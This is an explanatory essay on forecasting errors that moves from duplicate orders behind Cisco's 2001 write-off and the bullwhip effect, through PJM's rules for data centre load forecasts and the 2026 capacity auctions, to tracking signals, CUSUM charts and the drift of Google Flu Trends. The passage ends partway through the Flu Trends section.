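Manufacturers had met the problem before. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, describe how computer makers in the 1980s feared a shortage of memory chips, placed duplicate orders with several suppliers and cancelled all but the first to deliver. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged and managers could not tell real ones from phantom ones. It lifted the rationing, many resellers cancelled, and the unnecessary stock and capacity cost it millions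 of dollars. Managers at Cisco could have read all this three years before their own shortage. (Electricity companies now face the same puzzle over requests for grid connections.)

An invented example shows how order numbers can mislead. A router maker sells through two distributors and can make 1,000 routers a month. In month 2, demand rises from 1,000 customers a month to 1,200 and stays there. Whenever there is a queue, half of the new customers order from both distributors. The maker serves customers on a first come, first served basis, and nobody gives up waiting.

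| Month | Customers who want a router | Bookings | Routers delivered | Cancellations | Orders outstanding at month's end | Customers really waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 600 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
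| 6 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Demand rises by 20 per cent in month 2, but bookings rise by 80 per cent. The maker treats the bookings as real demand and expands to 1,800 routers a month, which clears the backlog in month 5. Customers then stop ordering twice, and in month 6 bookings and sales both fall by a third, although demand has not changed. If demand had also fallen by a quarter, to 900, bookings would have halved.

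The cancellations mislead the maker too. Long waits have lost it no sales, but from month 2 to month 4 it sees 500 cancellations a month, with an average of 450 orders outstanding. It would conclude that the average customer loses patience after about four weeks (450 ÷ 500 = 0.9 months) and that long waits are losing it many sales.

Subtracting cancellations from bookings gives 1,300 a month, which is much closer to the true figure. But customers cancel the spare order only when a router arrives. With a 26-week wait, a Cisco customer who placed a duplicate order in September might not have cancelled it until March.

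### What Armony and Plambeck proved

Mor Armony of New York University and Erica Plambeck of Stanford tried to explain Cisco's write-off in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* (2005). They model one manufacturer and two distributors, with customers arriving at random. A customer who finds both distributors out of stock orders from both with a fixed probability. Customers also give up after a random time. The manufacturer sees every order and cancellation but doesn't know that some orders are duplicates, and uses the estimates that would be most accurate if there were none.

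Armony and Plambeck prove that she will overestimate demand, and by how much:

error in demand = true demand × share of waiting customers who order twice × share of the time that both distributors are out of stock

In months 2 to 4 of the example, the error is 1,200 × 0.5 × 1, or 600 a month. If both distributors had been out of stock only a tenth of the time, it would have been 60 a month.

They also prove that she will overestimate how quickly customers give up:

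error in cancellation rate = production rate × share of the time that any duplicates are outstanding ÷ average number of orders outstanding

In their model the distributors serve customers with duplicate orders first, so as long as duplicates remain, every router the factory ships causes a false cancellation. More capacity reduces the error in demand, because the distributors run out less often. It doesn't always reduce the error in the cancellation rate, because that error is zero if the factory makes nothing and grows when it starts to deliver.

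Armony and Plambeck used numerical examples to study the effect on investment. A manufacturer who keeps re-estimating demand and adjusting her capacity ends up with too much, by 20 per cent in one example, according to MH&L, a logistics trade magazine. She can also build too little for a while if capacity is expensive and she starts with ample capacity, so that duplicate orders hardly inflate her estimate of demand. She then overlooks that customers who order from both distributors can use a router from either, which can make extra capacity more valuable than she thinks.

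To correct for duplicate orders, the manufacturer has to leave them out of its counts of orders, cancellations and backlog. It needs customers' names from its distributors to recognise when the same customer has ordered from two of them. Plambeck told MH&L that Intel and other chip makers considered bookings useless because they found it too difficult to separate duplicates from true demand.

Armony and Plambeck conclude that estimation errors caused Cisco's write-off and that the downturn was not solely to blame. The second claim is well supported, since in their model a manufacturer overbuilds even when demand is perfectly steady. But the model contains no Cisco data, and Plambeck called it "not very realistic". Without a count of Cisco's duplicate orders, nobody can tell how much of the $2.25 billion write-off came from duplicates and how much from customers who stopped buying.

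### The bullwhip effect

Duplicate orders are an extreme case of the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than the sales behind them and the swings grow at each step from shop to factory. Procter & Gamble noticed the effect in orders for nappies. Babies used nappies at a steady rate, but distributors' orders varied a good deal, and Procter & Gamble's orders to its suppliers varied even more.

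It is tempting to blame panicky buyers. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, proved that calm, well-informed ones produce the effect too. They name four causes: buyers who update their forecasts, orders in large batches, changing prices, and rationing. Updating alone is enough. If a week of high sales tends to be followed by another, a shop that keeps the right amount of stock will order

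order = last week's sales + k × (last week's sales − sales the week before)

where k = r(1 − r^(L+1)) ÷ (1 − r), r is the correlation between one week's sales and the next, and L is the lead time in weeks. Take r = 0.8 and suppose that sales jump by 100. If goods arrive at once, k is 0.8 and the order rises by 180. With a lead time of four weeks, k is 2.69 and the order rises by 369. At 26 weeks it rises by 499. A supplier that treats those orders as final demand and forecasts from them will exaggerate the jump again, so the lengthening of Cisco's delivery times would by itself have made its distributors' orders more erratic.

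Rationing distorts orders further. If a manufacturer shares out scarce goods in proportion to orders, a shop that asks for exactly what it needs will receive less. Lee and colleagues prove that every shop will then order more than it would if supply were unlimited, and warn that the orders may have "little or even negative informational value". *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* later found this behaviour in transactions for 3,251 products in a 73-store chain over 1,370 days. When supplies ran short upstream, the stores rushed to build their own stocks, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 per cent. The increase is modest, but shops restocking shelves have less reason to panic than a company waiting half a year for equipment it needs to operate.

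Manufacturers can remove customers' reason to exaggerate their orders. General Motors allocated scarce cars by dealers' past sales, so a larger order gained a dealer nothing. Other companies limited changes to orders by contract. In one common arrangement, a buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery, may change it by up to 30 per cent four weeks later and by up to 15 per cent four weeks after that, and must then take the quantity it last requested. Cisco's distributors, however, could generally return unsold stock.

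### Signals outside the order book

For nearly a year before the write-off, there were signs of trouble that did not depend on bookings, though some would have been much more useful at the time than others.

| Signal | When Cisco could have read it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' access to capital | From about the middle of 2000, as internet companies failed | Other customers were still ordering heavily |
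| Stocks at contract manufacturers | During 2000 | Cisco would have had to ask |
| Budgets of large carriers | December 2000 | Cisco had already committed itself to components |
| Rivals' warnings and job cuts | Before February 2001 | A rival's bad quarter can mean that Cisco is winning its customers |
| Cancellations | Probably early 2001 | Customers cancel duplicates only after a delivery |
| Chip industry statistics | January 2001 | In the autumn they had still pointed to a boom |
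| Prices of used Cisco equipment | By May 2001 | Nobody had to sell until after going bust |

Capital was the best of these, because many of the companies that bought networking equipment were spending investors' money and were bound to stop ordering when the investors stopped paying. Cisco was also well placed to notice, because it had lent customers money to buy its products. At the end of December 2000, telephone and internet companies owed it $475 million. By the following May it had $800 million in outstanding loans and had set aside $700 million in case customers failed to repay. A lender would normally ask how many months of cash a borrower has left, and Cisco could have used the answer in its sales forecast.

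Contract manufacturers, which make electronics for many brands at once, could see their clients' combined orders. Flextronics, which worked for Cisco and several of its rivals, saw its inventories grow from $470 million to $1.7 billion during 2000. When CFO, a magazine for finance directors, asked whether such companies could have warned their clients, a Flextronics vice president said he didn't think any of them had done so before.

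Published statistics would have given little early warning. American makers of chips and related components were running at 97 per cent of capacity in the third quarter of 2000, which would have reassured anyone who feared a slump. By January 2001, makers of chip-making equipment were receiving only 80 cents of new orders for every dollar they billed, but Cisco's own orders were already falling by then. Resale prices are a good indicator in principle, since a failed company's router competes directly with a new one. But the reports of cheap Cisco equipment on eBay date from the spring of 2001, so it isn't clear that a buyer watching the site in September 2000 would have noticed anything.

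Cisco could also have used its own delivery times as a simple trigger, because duplicate orders become common when waits are long. It could have decided in advance that once any product took more than eight weeks to deliver, it would phone 200 of the customers waiting for it and ask whether they had also ordered it elsewhere. Some would have lied, but the calls would have cost very little. Cisco's stock of raw materials rose from $145 million in July 2000 to $947 million in April 2001, even after the write-off.

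### Could anybody have foreseen it?

Chambers compared the fall to a once-in-a-century flood and told analysts that Cisco's models had never allowed for a fall so large, the Los Angeles Times reported. He said elsewhere that Cisco balanced its books nightly, but "no system can protect you from that". Kevin O'Marah of AMR Research, a technology analysis firm, agreed, asking CFO magazine whether anyone could imagine a forecasting system that covered a swing from 40 per cent growth to a 10 per cent fall.

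Other companies' results support them. The chip maker Altera shipped 25 per cent fewer units to distributors in the last quarter of 2000 than it had expected, and later wrote down $115 million of inventory. Micron wrote down $260 million. Cisco had in any case planned to use a slowdown to work through its backlog. Techdirt's *What Went Wrong At Cisco* (2001), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says this would have been a smart move if the slowdown had been milder.

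But Cisco could have bought fewer components without predicting the size of the fall, if it had doubted that the orders in its 26-week queue all came from separate customers with money. Dan Pleshko, the Flextronics vice president, thought telecoms companies had forgotten about business cycles, whereas personal computer makers had already been through a couple. In April 2001, Cisco still expected its part of the industry to grow by 30 to 50 per cent a year in the long term.

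Cisco's profit margins are a better defence of its stockpile than the flood. Its products earned a gross margin of about 65 per cent in the year to July 2000, so losing the sale of a $100 product because it was out of stock lost Cisco about $65, while making one that nobody bought wasted about $35. At that margin, it is worth making another unit whenever the chance of selling it is above 35 per cent, and a company that follows this rule will often have surplus stock. But this assumes that Cisco lost the sale whenever a customer had to wait. If four in five customers would have waited, running out would have cost only $13 on average, and another unit would have been worth making only if the chance of selling it was above 73 per cent. So the stockpile was sensible only if Cisco was right about how long its customers would wait, and cancelled duplicate orders made them look less patient than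 they were.

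## An industry changes: forecasting electricity demand from data centres

A developer can ask several electricity companies for a connection before deciding where to put a data centre, much as Cisco's customers ordered one router from two distributors. In 13 American states and the District of Columbia, PJM Interconnection, which runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people, has to work out how many of these requests will become real demand. Every January PJM publishes a 20-year forecast, which it uses to plan power lines and decide how much generating capacity to buy. It buys capacity at auctions, normally about three years in advance, by paying the owners of power stations to be available when demand peaks. Customers pay for that capacity through their bills, whether or not the demand arrives.

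PJM measures demand, which engineers call load, in megawatts (MW), and 1,000 MW is one gigawatt (GW). In January 2026, PJM forecast a peak of about 156,000 MW for that summer.

### A model of homes, offices and factories

PJM's model, which PJM's *2026 Long-Term Load Forecast Supplement* (2026) describes in full, starts with three sectors. For homes, PJM multiplies the number of customers by their average use, which depends on the weather, household size, income and the appliances people own. For factories, it relies on output and the electricity needed per unit of output. For shops, offices and other commercial buildings, it takes the electricity needed for heating, cooling, lighting, computers and so on, and scales it by an economic index:

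index = 0.3 × service jobs + 0.3 × service output + 0.4 × working-age population

PJM estimated these models on data from 2015 to 2024 and took its economic projections from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. The results then go into 24 regression models for each zone, one for each hour of the day. A zone is roughly the territory of one electricity company.

In the last step, PJM runs the hourly models on the actual weather of every year from 1994 to 2024. It also shifts each year's weather by up to six days in either direction, so that a heatwave that fell on a weekend also falls on working days. The 31 years and 13 versions of each, including the unshifted one, give 403 versions of each future year. PJM uses the median peak as its base forecast and the 90th percentile to study emergencies.

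The method suits customers who behave like those of the past ten years. It can also account for a break in that behaviour, but only once the break is over and in the data. To stop the pandemic from distorting its estimates, for example, PJM added variables for three phases of it, the last ending in April 2021.

Data centre demand is harder to forecast because it depends little on the model's inputs. Suppose a zone has a million service workers and commercial demand of 3,000 MW, and a data centre opens that employs 150 people and draws 420 MW. The new jobs raise employment by 0.015 per cent and the index by 0.0045 per cent, so the model adds only about 0.1 MW to its forecast. Service output might add a little more, but no plausible forecast from Moody's would make up the difference.

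PJM's records include demand from some data centres, mainly in Virginia. If that demand were left in, the regression would attribute its growth to jobs or population and project it forward on that basis. According to *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026), PJM avoids this by subtracting the data centres' past demand from both the commercial sales figures and the hourly records, estimating the model on what remains, and then adding back a separate forecast of all data centre demand, old and new. In zones with no data centres in their history, it only adds the forecast demand of new ones.

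PJM's forecast for data centres is in effect a very large overlay on its model. PJM expects their demand to grow by 70 GW by 2038, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026), a report in the trade publication Utility Dive. That is about as much as the whole rise in the summer peak that PJM forecasts over the next ten years, so very little of the growth comes from the model itself.

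### What the electricity companies report

PJM has no queue of its own for large customers applying to connect, so it depends on the companies that serve them. Each July it asks those companies what large loads they expect. They reply in September and present their figures at a public meeting. PJM shows its provisional decisions in November and publishes the forecast in January.

The electricity companies know their customers, but they have reasons to report high figures. In the United States, they usually earn a regulated return on the lines and substations they build, and under the usual rules customers elsewhere in PJM share the cost of any capacity bought for demand that never appears. So PJM cannot treat the sum of their reports as a forecast.

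In July 2025 it published the rules it would use to judge them. PJM's *Load Adjustment Request Implementation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of binding commitment:

- An electric service obligation binds the customer, who undertakes to build the site and to pay the charges for the load requested. Under a "take or pay" contract, for example, the customer owes a set share of the bill even if it uses no electricity.
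- A construction commitment binds the electricity company, which has a legal duty to build the equipment needed to serve the load, or at least has the work in its spending plan.

A take-or-pay contract is a good indicator of demand because the customer can't cancel it for free, as Cisco's customers could with their duplicate orders. PJM accepts a construction commitment instead, but this is weaker evidence because it mainly shows that the electricity company believes in the project.

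### One project, step by step

*Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2025) shows how PJM applied the rules to each zone for the January 2026 forecast. For example, a developer might ask for a 600 MW connection in a zone that received PJM's standard treatment, such as PPL's in Pennsylvania. It plans to open in July 2027 and reach full size a year later.

PJM considers requests of 50 MW or more, so this one is large enough. PJM also checks whether its model already covers the load. The model doesn't already cover a data centre's load, but PJM turned down a car-battery plant near Chicago and several other industrial projects because its economic data already included growth in manufacturing.

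PJM marks a project "firm" if it has a binding commitment, and "non-firm" if the developer has only a preliminary agreement or has asked for a study.

Data centres rarely draw all the power they ask for. Unless the electricity company has evidence of a higher figure, PJM assumes they will draw 70 per cent of it, so the 600 MW becomes 420 MW.

PJM allows at least 36 months for a data centre to ramp up to full demand. It therefore replaces the developer's one-year ramp-up with a three-year one, and counts 140 MW in July 2028, 280 MW in July 2029 and 420 MW in July 2030.

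**Discount.** A non-firm project counts for nothing before 2030. From then on, PJM halves it, which leaves 210 MW.

PJM compares the total with outside projections of national data centre growth and scales down the non-firm projects to fit. For example, a hypothetical scaling factor of 0.8 would reduce a 210 MW non-firm project to 168 MW.

| Summer | Developer's request | Counted if firm | Counted if non-firm |
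|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 600 MW | 140 MW | 0 |
| 2029 | 600 MW | 280 MW | 0 |
| 2030 | 600 MW | 420 MW | 168 MW |
| 2031 | 600 MW | 420 MW | 168 MW |

For a firm project, the ramp-up rule makes the biggest difference at first and none after three years, while the 70 per cent figure continues to apply. For a non-firm project, almost everything depends on the commitment. The commitment also determines whether the project can affect the capacity auctions, because PJM counts only firm projects in them.

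### Where the rules could go wrong

The 50 per cent discount is a default. PJM prefers a probability based on each company's own records, and asks for one. Those records might show, for example, what share of the projects reaching a given stage later drew power. Few places have had large data centres long enough to have such records.

Even if the probability is correct, the weighted figure of 168 MW is right only on average, because this data centre will need either 420 MW or nothing. With a hundred independent projects of this size, each with an even chance of being built, total demand would be about 21,000 MW, give or take 2,100. With four, it would be 840 MW, give or take 420. But the projects aren't independent, since they all rely on the same few technology companies continuing to spend heavily on artificial intelligence. If those companies cut back together, many of the hundred projects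 would disappear at once, as Cisco's internet customers did.

Duplicate requests are a separate problem. Suppose the developer will certainly build one data centre but has asked three companies for a connection. PJM would count half of each request, or 630 MW in all, for a site that will draw 420 MW. Halving would give the right total if the developer had asked only two companies.

The national check guards against both errors, because the country can't build more data centres than there are chips, money and customers for. Mooney estimated that PJM had about 40 per cent of American data centres in 2025 and that outside projections supported growth of up to about 30 GW in its region by 2030. Non-firm requests went far beyond that. But the check isn't fully independent, because PJM based its estimate partly on the electricity companies' requests. It also used published work by consultancies,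 the Financial Times and the energy research firm BloombergNEF, and a commercial database of existing and planned sites that draws on public sources and industry contacts. A developer who announces the same project in three states could inflate the database as well as the requests.

PJM also varied the rules by zone. It accepted American Electric Power's non-firm total as submitted because the company had already cut its customers' requests by more than half. It also accepted the company's higher rate of use because past data supported it. Dominion Energy in Virginia uses its own model, and its forecast didn't exceed the demand its customers had already committed to, so PJM treated all of it as firm. Commonwealth Edison's projects counted as firm if they had a construction commitment and a deposit, and FirstEnergy's if they had a contract or were under construction. These are sensible uses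 of local knowledge, but they mean that a firm megawatt may be more certain in one zone than in another.

### The January 2026 forecast

The new rules helped lower the forecast for the next few years, but the long-run forecast was still higher than before. PJM's load forecast report (2026) gives exact changes for three years, and Mooney's January presentation gives rounded changes for three more.

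| Summer | Change from the forecast made a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 2026 | −2,564 MW (−1.6%) |
| 2027 | About −3,700 MW (−2.3%) |
| 2028 | −4,414 MW (−2.6%) |
| 2029 | About −4,600 MW (−2.7%) |
| 2031 | −1,630 MW (−0.8%) |
| 2040 | About +18,600 MW (+7.8%) |

Data centres account for only part of the cuts. PJM also lowered its forecast for electric vehicles and updated its economic data. But it says that distinguishing firm from non-firm projects reduced the adjustments for large loads in the early years.

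PJM expects its summer peak to reach 222,106 MW in 2036, which is 65,733 MW more than in 2026. It expects yearly consumption to rise faster, by 5.3 per cent a year against 3.6 per cent for the peak. The extra consumption in 2036 averages about 66,400 MW over the year, almost exactly the rise in the peak. Households and offices use much less at night and in spring, so growth in their demand would raise the average by less than the peak. The new demand in the forecast is nearly constant, as one would expect of data centres.

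Forecast errors about data centres can last longer than errors caused by weather. After a summer cooler than the median, demand returns to normal the next year, but if a planned data centre doesn't open, the forecast is too high by that centre's expected demand in every hour of every year until PJM revises it.

### The accuracy report of May 2026

People often ask PJM how certain its data centre figures are. It will now compare its forecasts with actual demand every May, according to *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026). The first comparison (PJM, 2026) covers the July 2025 peak and uses a forecast from January 2025.

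| Zone | Forecast | Actual | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | +593 MW |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | −35 MW |
| Commonwealth Edison | 546 MW | 623 MW | +77 MW |
| Public Service Electric and Gas | 289 MW | 255 MW | −34 MW |
| Total | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | +601 MW |

Demand was 8 per cent above the forecast, and nearly all of the error was in Dominion's zone. PJM had also forecast 169 MW in four other zones but shows no actual figures for them. One of them has a single large customer, whose use PJM keeps private, and the other three had no past data. Even if those zones used nothing, the overall forecast would still have been too low.

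The only published test so far goes against the suspicion that PJM exaggerates demand from data centres. But it is a mild test, because the forecast looked only six months ahead and most of the sites that mattered were already running or nearly finished. PJM also made the forecast before the firm and non-firm rules existed, so the test can't show whether halving non-firm projects is right. To test that, PJM would have to record how it classed each project and check years later whether the project opened on time and at the expected size.

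The test is also most informative about Dominion, which had 68 per cent of the large load in July 2025 but which PJM expects to have 36 per cent in 2030. The growth will come increasingly from zones such as Dayton, in Ohio, which had no large data centres to measure.

### A shortfall that almost vanished

In PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, for the year from mid-2028 to mid-2029, the price reached its permitted maximum, and PJM was still 6,831 MW short of the capacity it wanted. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy said the result showed that the system had failed to attract new power stations or persuade customers to use less at peak times.

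PJM proposed to fill the gap with a one-off purchase, the "reliability backstop", with contracts of up to 15 years for new sources of supply. It planned to take offers from 30 September. But the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, approved only part of the plan because of concerns over who would pay, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*. It also paused the whole purchase for five months to settle the open questions.

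PJM had started work on its next forecast, due in January 2027, under tighter guidelines. PJM (2026) announced on 29 September that electricity companies now had to ask their large customers whether they were making the same request elsewhere, and had to give state regulators a chance to comment. A standard template required details of each contract. PJM also hired the consultancy Charles River Associates to study how fast data centres could grow, given the spread of artificial intelligence and the limits on power and materials. Asking about duplicates is a simple check, similar to one Cisco could have made by telephone, but a developer who wants to keep three options open has a reason not to answer frankly.

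That autumn the electricity companies lowered their forecasts. As a result, the backstop might need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of about 6,800 MW, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

The boom continues despite the 91 per cent fall in the shortfall, which is a small difference between two very large numbers. PJM's January forecast for the summer of 2028 was about 165,000 MW, so a cut of 6,200 MW is less than 4 per cent of it. If a buyer sizes a purchase by such a difference, a small error in the forecast causes a very large error in the purchase.

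Still, the figures that changed were supposed to be the reliable ones, since only firm projects can count in the auctions. Some projects may have shrunk, slipped by a year or dropped out. The companies may also have become more cautious as it became clearer who would have to pay. Under the amended plan that PJM (2026) filed on 29 October, each zone's share of the bill depends on how much its firm large loads grow between the summer of 2026 and the 2028 to 2029 year. A company that reports an extra 500 MW therefore raises the bill for suppliers in its zone. That should discourage inflated reports, but it could also encourage companies to report too little.

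Under the amended plan, the companies will report new figures before bidding opens on 1 March 2027, and PJM will set the final amount on 28 April. At PJM's maximum price, an average of $555 per megawatt per day, 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW about $130 million. The delay was useful because customers could have been paying for the larger amount until the 2040s if PJM had bought it in October.

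### Who pays for a wrong forecast

If the forecast is too high, customers pay for power stations that stand idle. If it is too low, PJM runs short of electricity on the hottest and coldest days and may have to cut some customers off.

One megawatt of capacity bought at $555 a day costs about $203,000 a year. Suppose each megawatt-hour people go without costs them $10,000 and, if the data centres arrive, each missing megawatt means 60 megawatt-hours of lost supply a year. The shortage then costs $600,000 per megawatt a year. On those figures, PJM should buy the extra capacity if the chance of the demand arriving is above 203 ÷ 600, or about 34 per cent. A forecaster who cared only about the total cost to society would therefore accept a good deal of idle capacity.

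The calculation changes if data centres can reduce their own demand. If one would switch off, or run its own generators, for $2,000 a megawatt-hour, 60 hours would cost $120,000 per megawatt, and buying the capacity would be a waste even if the demand were certain. Flexible customers therefore reduce the cost of forecasting either too much demand or too little. Patel (2026) reported in *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* that in August PJM was working on new rules for curtailing large loads, alongside the backstop.

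The people who pay for electricity capacity aren't always the ones who caused the cost. Data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from PJM's last four auctions, according to Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). That is about $450 for each of the 67 million people in the region, though businesses pay part of it. In September, Maryland's official advocate for electricity customers warned that PJM's backstop plan to buy power could expose those customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*, 2026).

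In November 2026, the market monitor and customer advocates from several states asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction, scheduled for 9 December. They argued that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused. On 27 November, the advocates of Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the request to FERC (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*).

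The advocates argue that developers may never build many of the data centres, and that ordinary households should not bear that risk. They want PJM to hold a separate auction for data centre demand, so that the companies behind it pay for the capacity they need. They add that FERC may be unable to undo the results once the auction is held, and that PJM would still have two and a half years to hold it.

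PJM's case rests on the risk of forecasting too little demand. Paula Conboy, who chairs its board, warned that taking data centres out of the forecast could reduce the supply PJM secures and weaken reliability. She also said that the price cap protects customers and that a delay only days before the auction would disrupt the market. PJM's lawyers argued that uncertainty about data centres is no different from the other uncertainties in its forecasts.

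The lawyers' argument is weak because PJM itself treats data centres differently from other sources of demand. It looks for signed commitments and has hired consultants to check the data-centre forecasts, but it does neither for demand from weather or households. Errors about the weather also tend to even out over the years, whereas errors about data centres last and could all be in the same direction. Conboy's point about supply is much stronger. Data centres were already drawing more than 8,000 MW in July 2025, and an auction that ignored them would leave PJM short of power that customers are certain to use. A separate auction would answer her objection only if it took place in time and attracted enough supply.

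The price cap limits what customers pay for each megawatt, but it protects them less than it seems to because July's price had already reached it. While PJM is thousands of megawatts short, a slightly lower forecast wouldn't reduce the price. Once the shortfall is close to zero, a small change in the forecast can determine whether customers pay the maximum or less. If the lower figures that the electricity companies reported in the autumn also hold for the year covered by the December auction, the forecast matters far more now than it did in July.

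PJM fixed the terms of the December auction before finishing its new forecast. It will publish that forecast in January, a few weeks after the auction.

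## Two models whose errors gave the warning: Google Flu Trends and Zillow Offers

PJM compares its data centre forecasts with actual demand once a year, so it could need several years to tell a faulty method from one unusual summer. An organisation that forecasts every week can find out much sooner and can automate the check. But every model makes some errors, so if the coat chain sells 40 fewer coats than forecast, the model may be out of date, or rain on Saturday may have kept shoppers at home.

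A run of bad weeks can show that a model is out of date, though a single one can't. A sound model's forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors mostly cancel when the analyst adds them up. If an assumption has failed, the errors tend to go in the same direction, and the sum keeps growing.

### The tracking signal and the CUSUM chart

The tracking signal compares that sum with the usual size of an error:

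tracking signal = sum of errors so far ÷ average size of the errors so far, ignoring plus and minus signs

Companies commonly investigate when it goes above +4 or below −4, although some allow as much as 8 for products that matter less.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart is a little more elaborate. Ewan Page, a Cambridge statistician, published it in 1954, and factories use it to notice when a machine has slipped out of adjustment. Applied to forecasts, it keeps two running totals, which both start at zero:

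"too high" total = the larger of 0 and (last week's total − this week's error − K)

"too low" total = the larger of 0 and (last week's total + this week's error − K)

K is an allowance for ordinary errors, and the alarm goes off when either total passes a limit, H. Analysts usually set K at half the standard deviation of the errors in normal times, and H at four or five times that standard deviation. The coat chain's errors had a standard deviation of 40 coats last year, so K is 20 and H is 160.

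Suppose that after the fifth week a second-hand site starts taking about 80 sales a week from the chain.

| Week | Forecast error | Sum of errors | Average size | Tracking signal | CUSUM "too high" total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | +50 | 50 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 | +20 | 40 | +0.5 | 10 |
| 3 | +40 | +60 | 40 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | +50 | 33 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | +30 | +80 | 32 | +2.5 | 0 |
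| 6 | −70 | +10 | 38 | +0.3 | 50 |
| 7 | −90 | −80 | 46 | −1.8 | 120 |
| 8 | −80 | −160 | 50 | −3.2 | **180** |
| 9 | −60 | −220 | 51 | **−4.3** | 220 |
| 10 | −100 | −320 | 56 | −5.7 | 300 |

The CUSUM chart raises the alarm in week 8 and the tracking signal in week 9. The tracking signal is slower because the first five weeks left a surplus of 80 coats, which the new errors had to cancel first. The CUSUM total can't fall below zero, so earlier errors in the opposite direction don't delay its alarm. For the tracking signal, the analyst also divides the running total of errors by their average size, which the large new errors raise, so the signal grows more slowly.

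If every error has the same sign, the tracking signal equals the number of errors, whatever their size. A forecast that is one coat too high every week will therefore set off the alarm in week 5, and so will one that is a thousand coats too high. The signal measures how one-sided the errors are, so somebody still has to judge whether they matter.

### Speed and false alarms

Lowering H makes the CUSUM chart signal a change sooner, but it also causes more false alarms. The averages below assume that the coat chain's errors follow a bell curve and are independent from week to week.

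| Limit H | Time between false alarms | Time to notice a lasting loss of 40 coats a week | Time to notice a lasting loss of 80 coats a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 59 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 2.7 weeks |
| 160 | 168 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| 200 | 465 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 4.0 weeks |

Lowering the limit from 200 to 120 reveals the larger loss about nine days sooner but gives the chain a false alarm roughly every fourteen months instead of every nine years. That trade-off is worthwhile for one product. A retailer with 500 products and a limit of four standard deviations would get about three false alarms a week, and its analysts might soon stop looking at them.

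Real errors also tend to come in runs, because a cold spell or a promotion can last for several weeks. False alarms will therefore be more common than in the table. Forecasters also can't measure an error until the actual figure arrives. The coat chain knows its sales on Sunday evening, but other forecasters wait weeks or months.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from search queries how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, publishes the same figure from surveillance reports, but typically about two weeks late. Google's estimate was available almost immediately.

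To build Google Flu Trends, engineers searched 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms will fit by coincidence, and others because they are also popular in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the start of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season. Google updated the model that year and made few changes to it until October 2013.

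In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was estimating more than twice the CDC's proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness. In *Mistaken Analysis*, the political scientist David Lazer and his colleagues (2014) found that the tool had been drifting away from the CDC's figures for some time. Its estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. In the 2011–12 season, a year before the *Nature* report, it was more than 50 per cent too high.

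A tracking signal would have caught this early. If the first five errors in that run were all on the same side, the signal would have passed its limit in the fifth week, and the CDC's figures would have confirmed it in early October 2011. If the eight exceptions all came at the start and the errors were of similar size, the signal would have needed 21 weeks. With the CDC's delay, that means late January 2012, still a year before the report in *Nature*.

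Lazer and his colleagues also asked whether Flu Trends was useful even at its best. They built a forecast from the CDC's past figures and the time of year, without search data, and compared its average error with that of Flu Trends over the same weeks.

| Method | Average size of error | Compared with Flu Trends |
|---|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 | |
| The CDC's earlier figures and the season | 0.311 | 36% smaller |
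| Both, with Flu Trends' own recent errors | 0.232 | 52% smaller |

Flu changes slowly enough from week to week that three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Google's up-to-date searches did. The last row is more useful to a forecaster. Flu Trends' errors were predictable because an overestimate one week usually meant another the next, and their size varied with the season. Using past errors to correct new estimates could more than halve the errors. The searches contained information about flu that the older CDC figures lacked, but Google published its estimates without this correction.

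### Why the searches stopped matching the flu

Most commentators blamed alarming press stories about flu in the winter of 2012–13, which could have led healthy people to search for it. This may explain part of that winter's error, but it can't explain two years of overestimates, and the updated model had coped with earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu.

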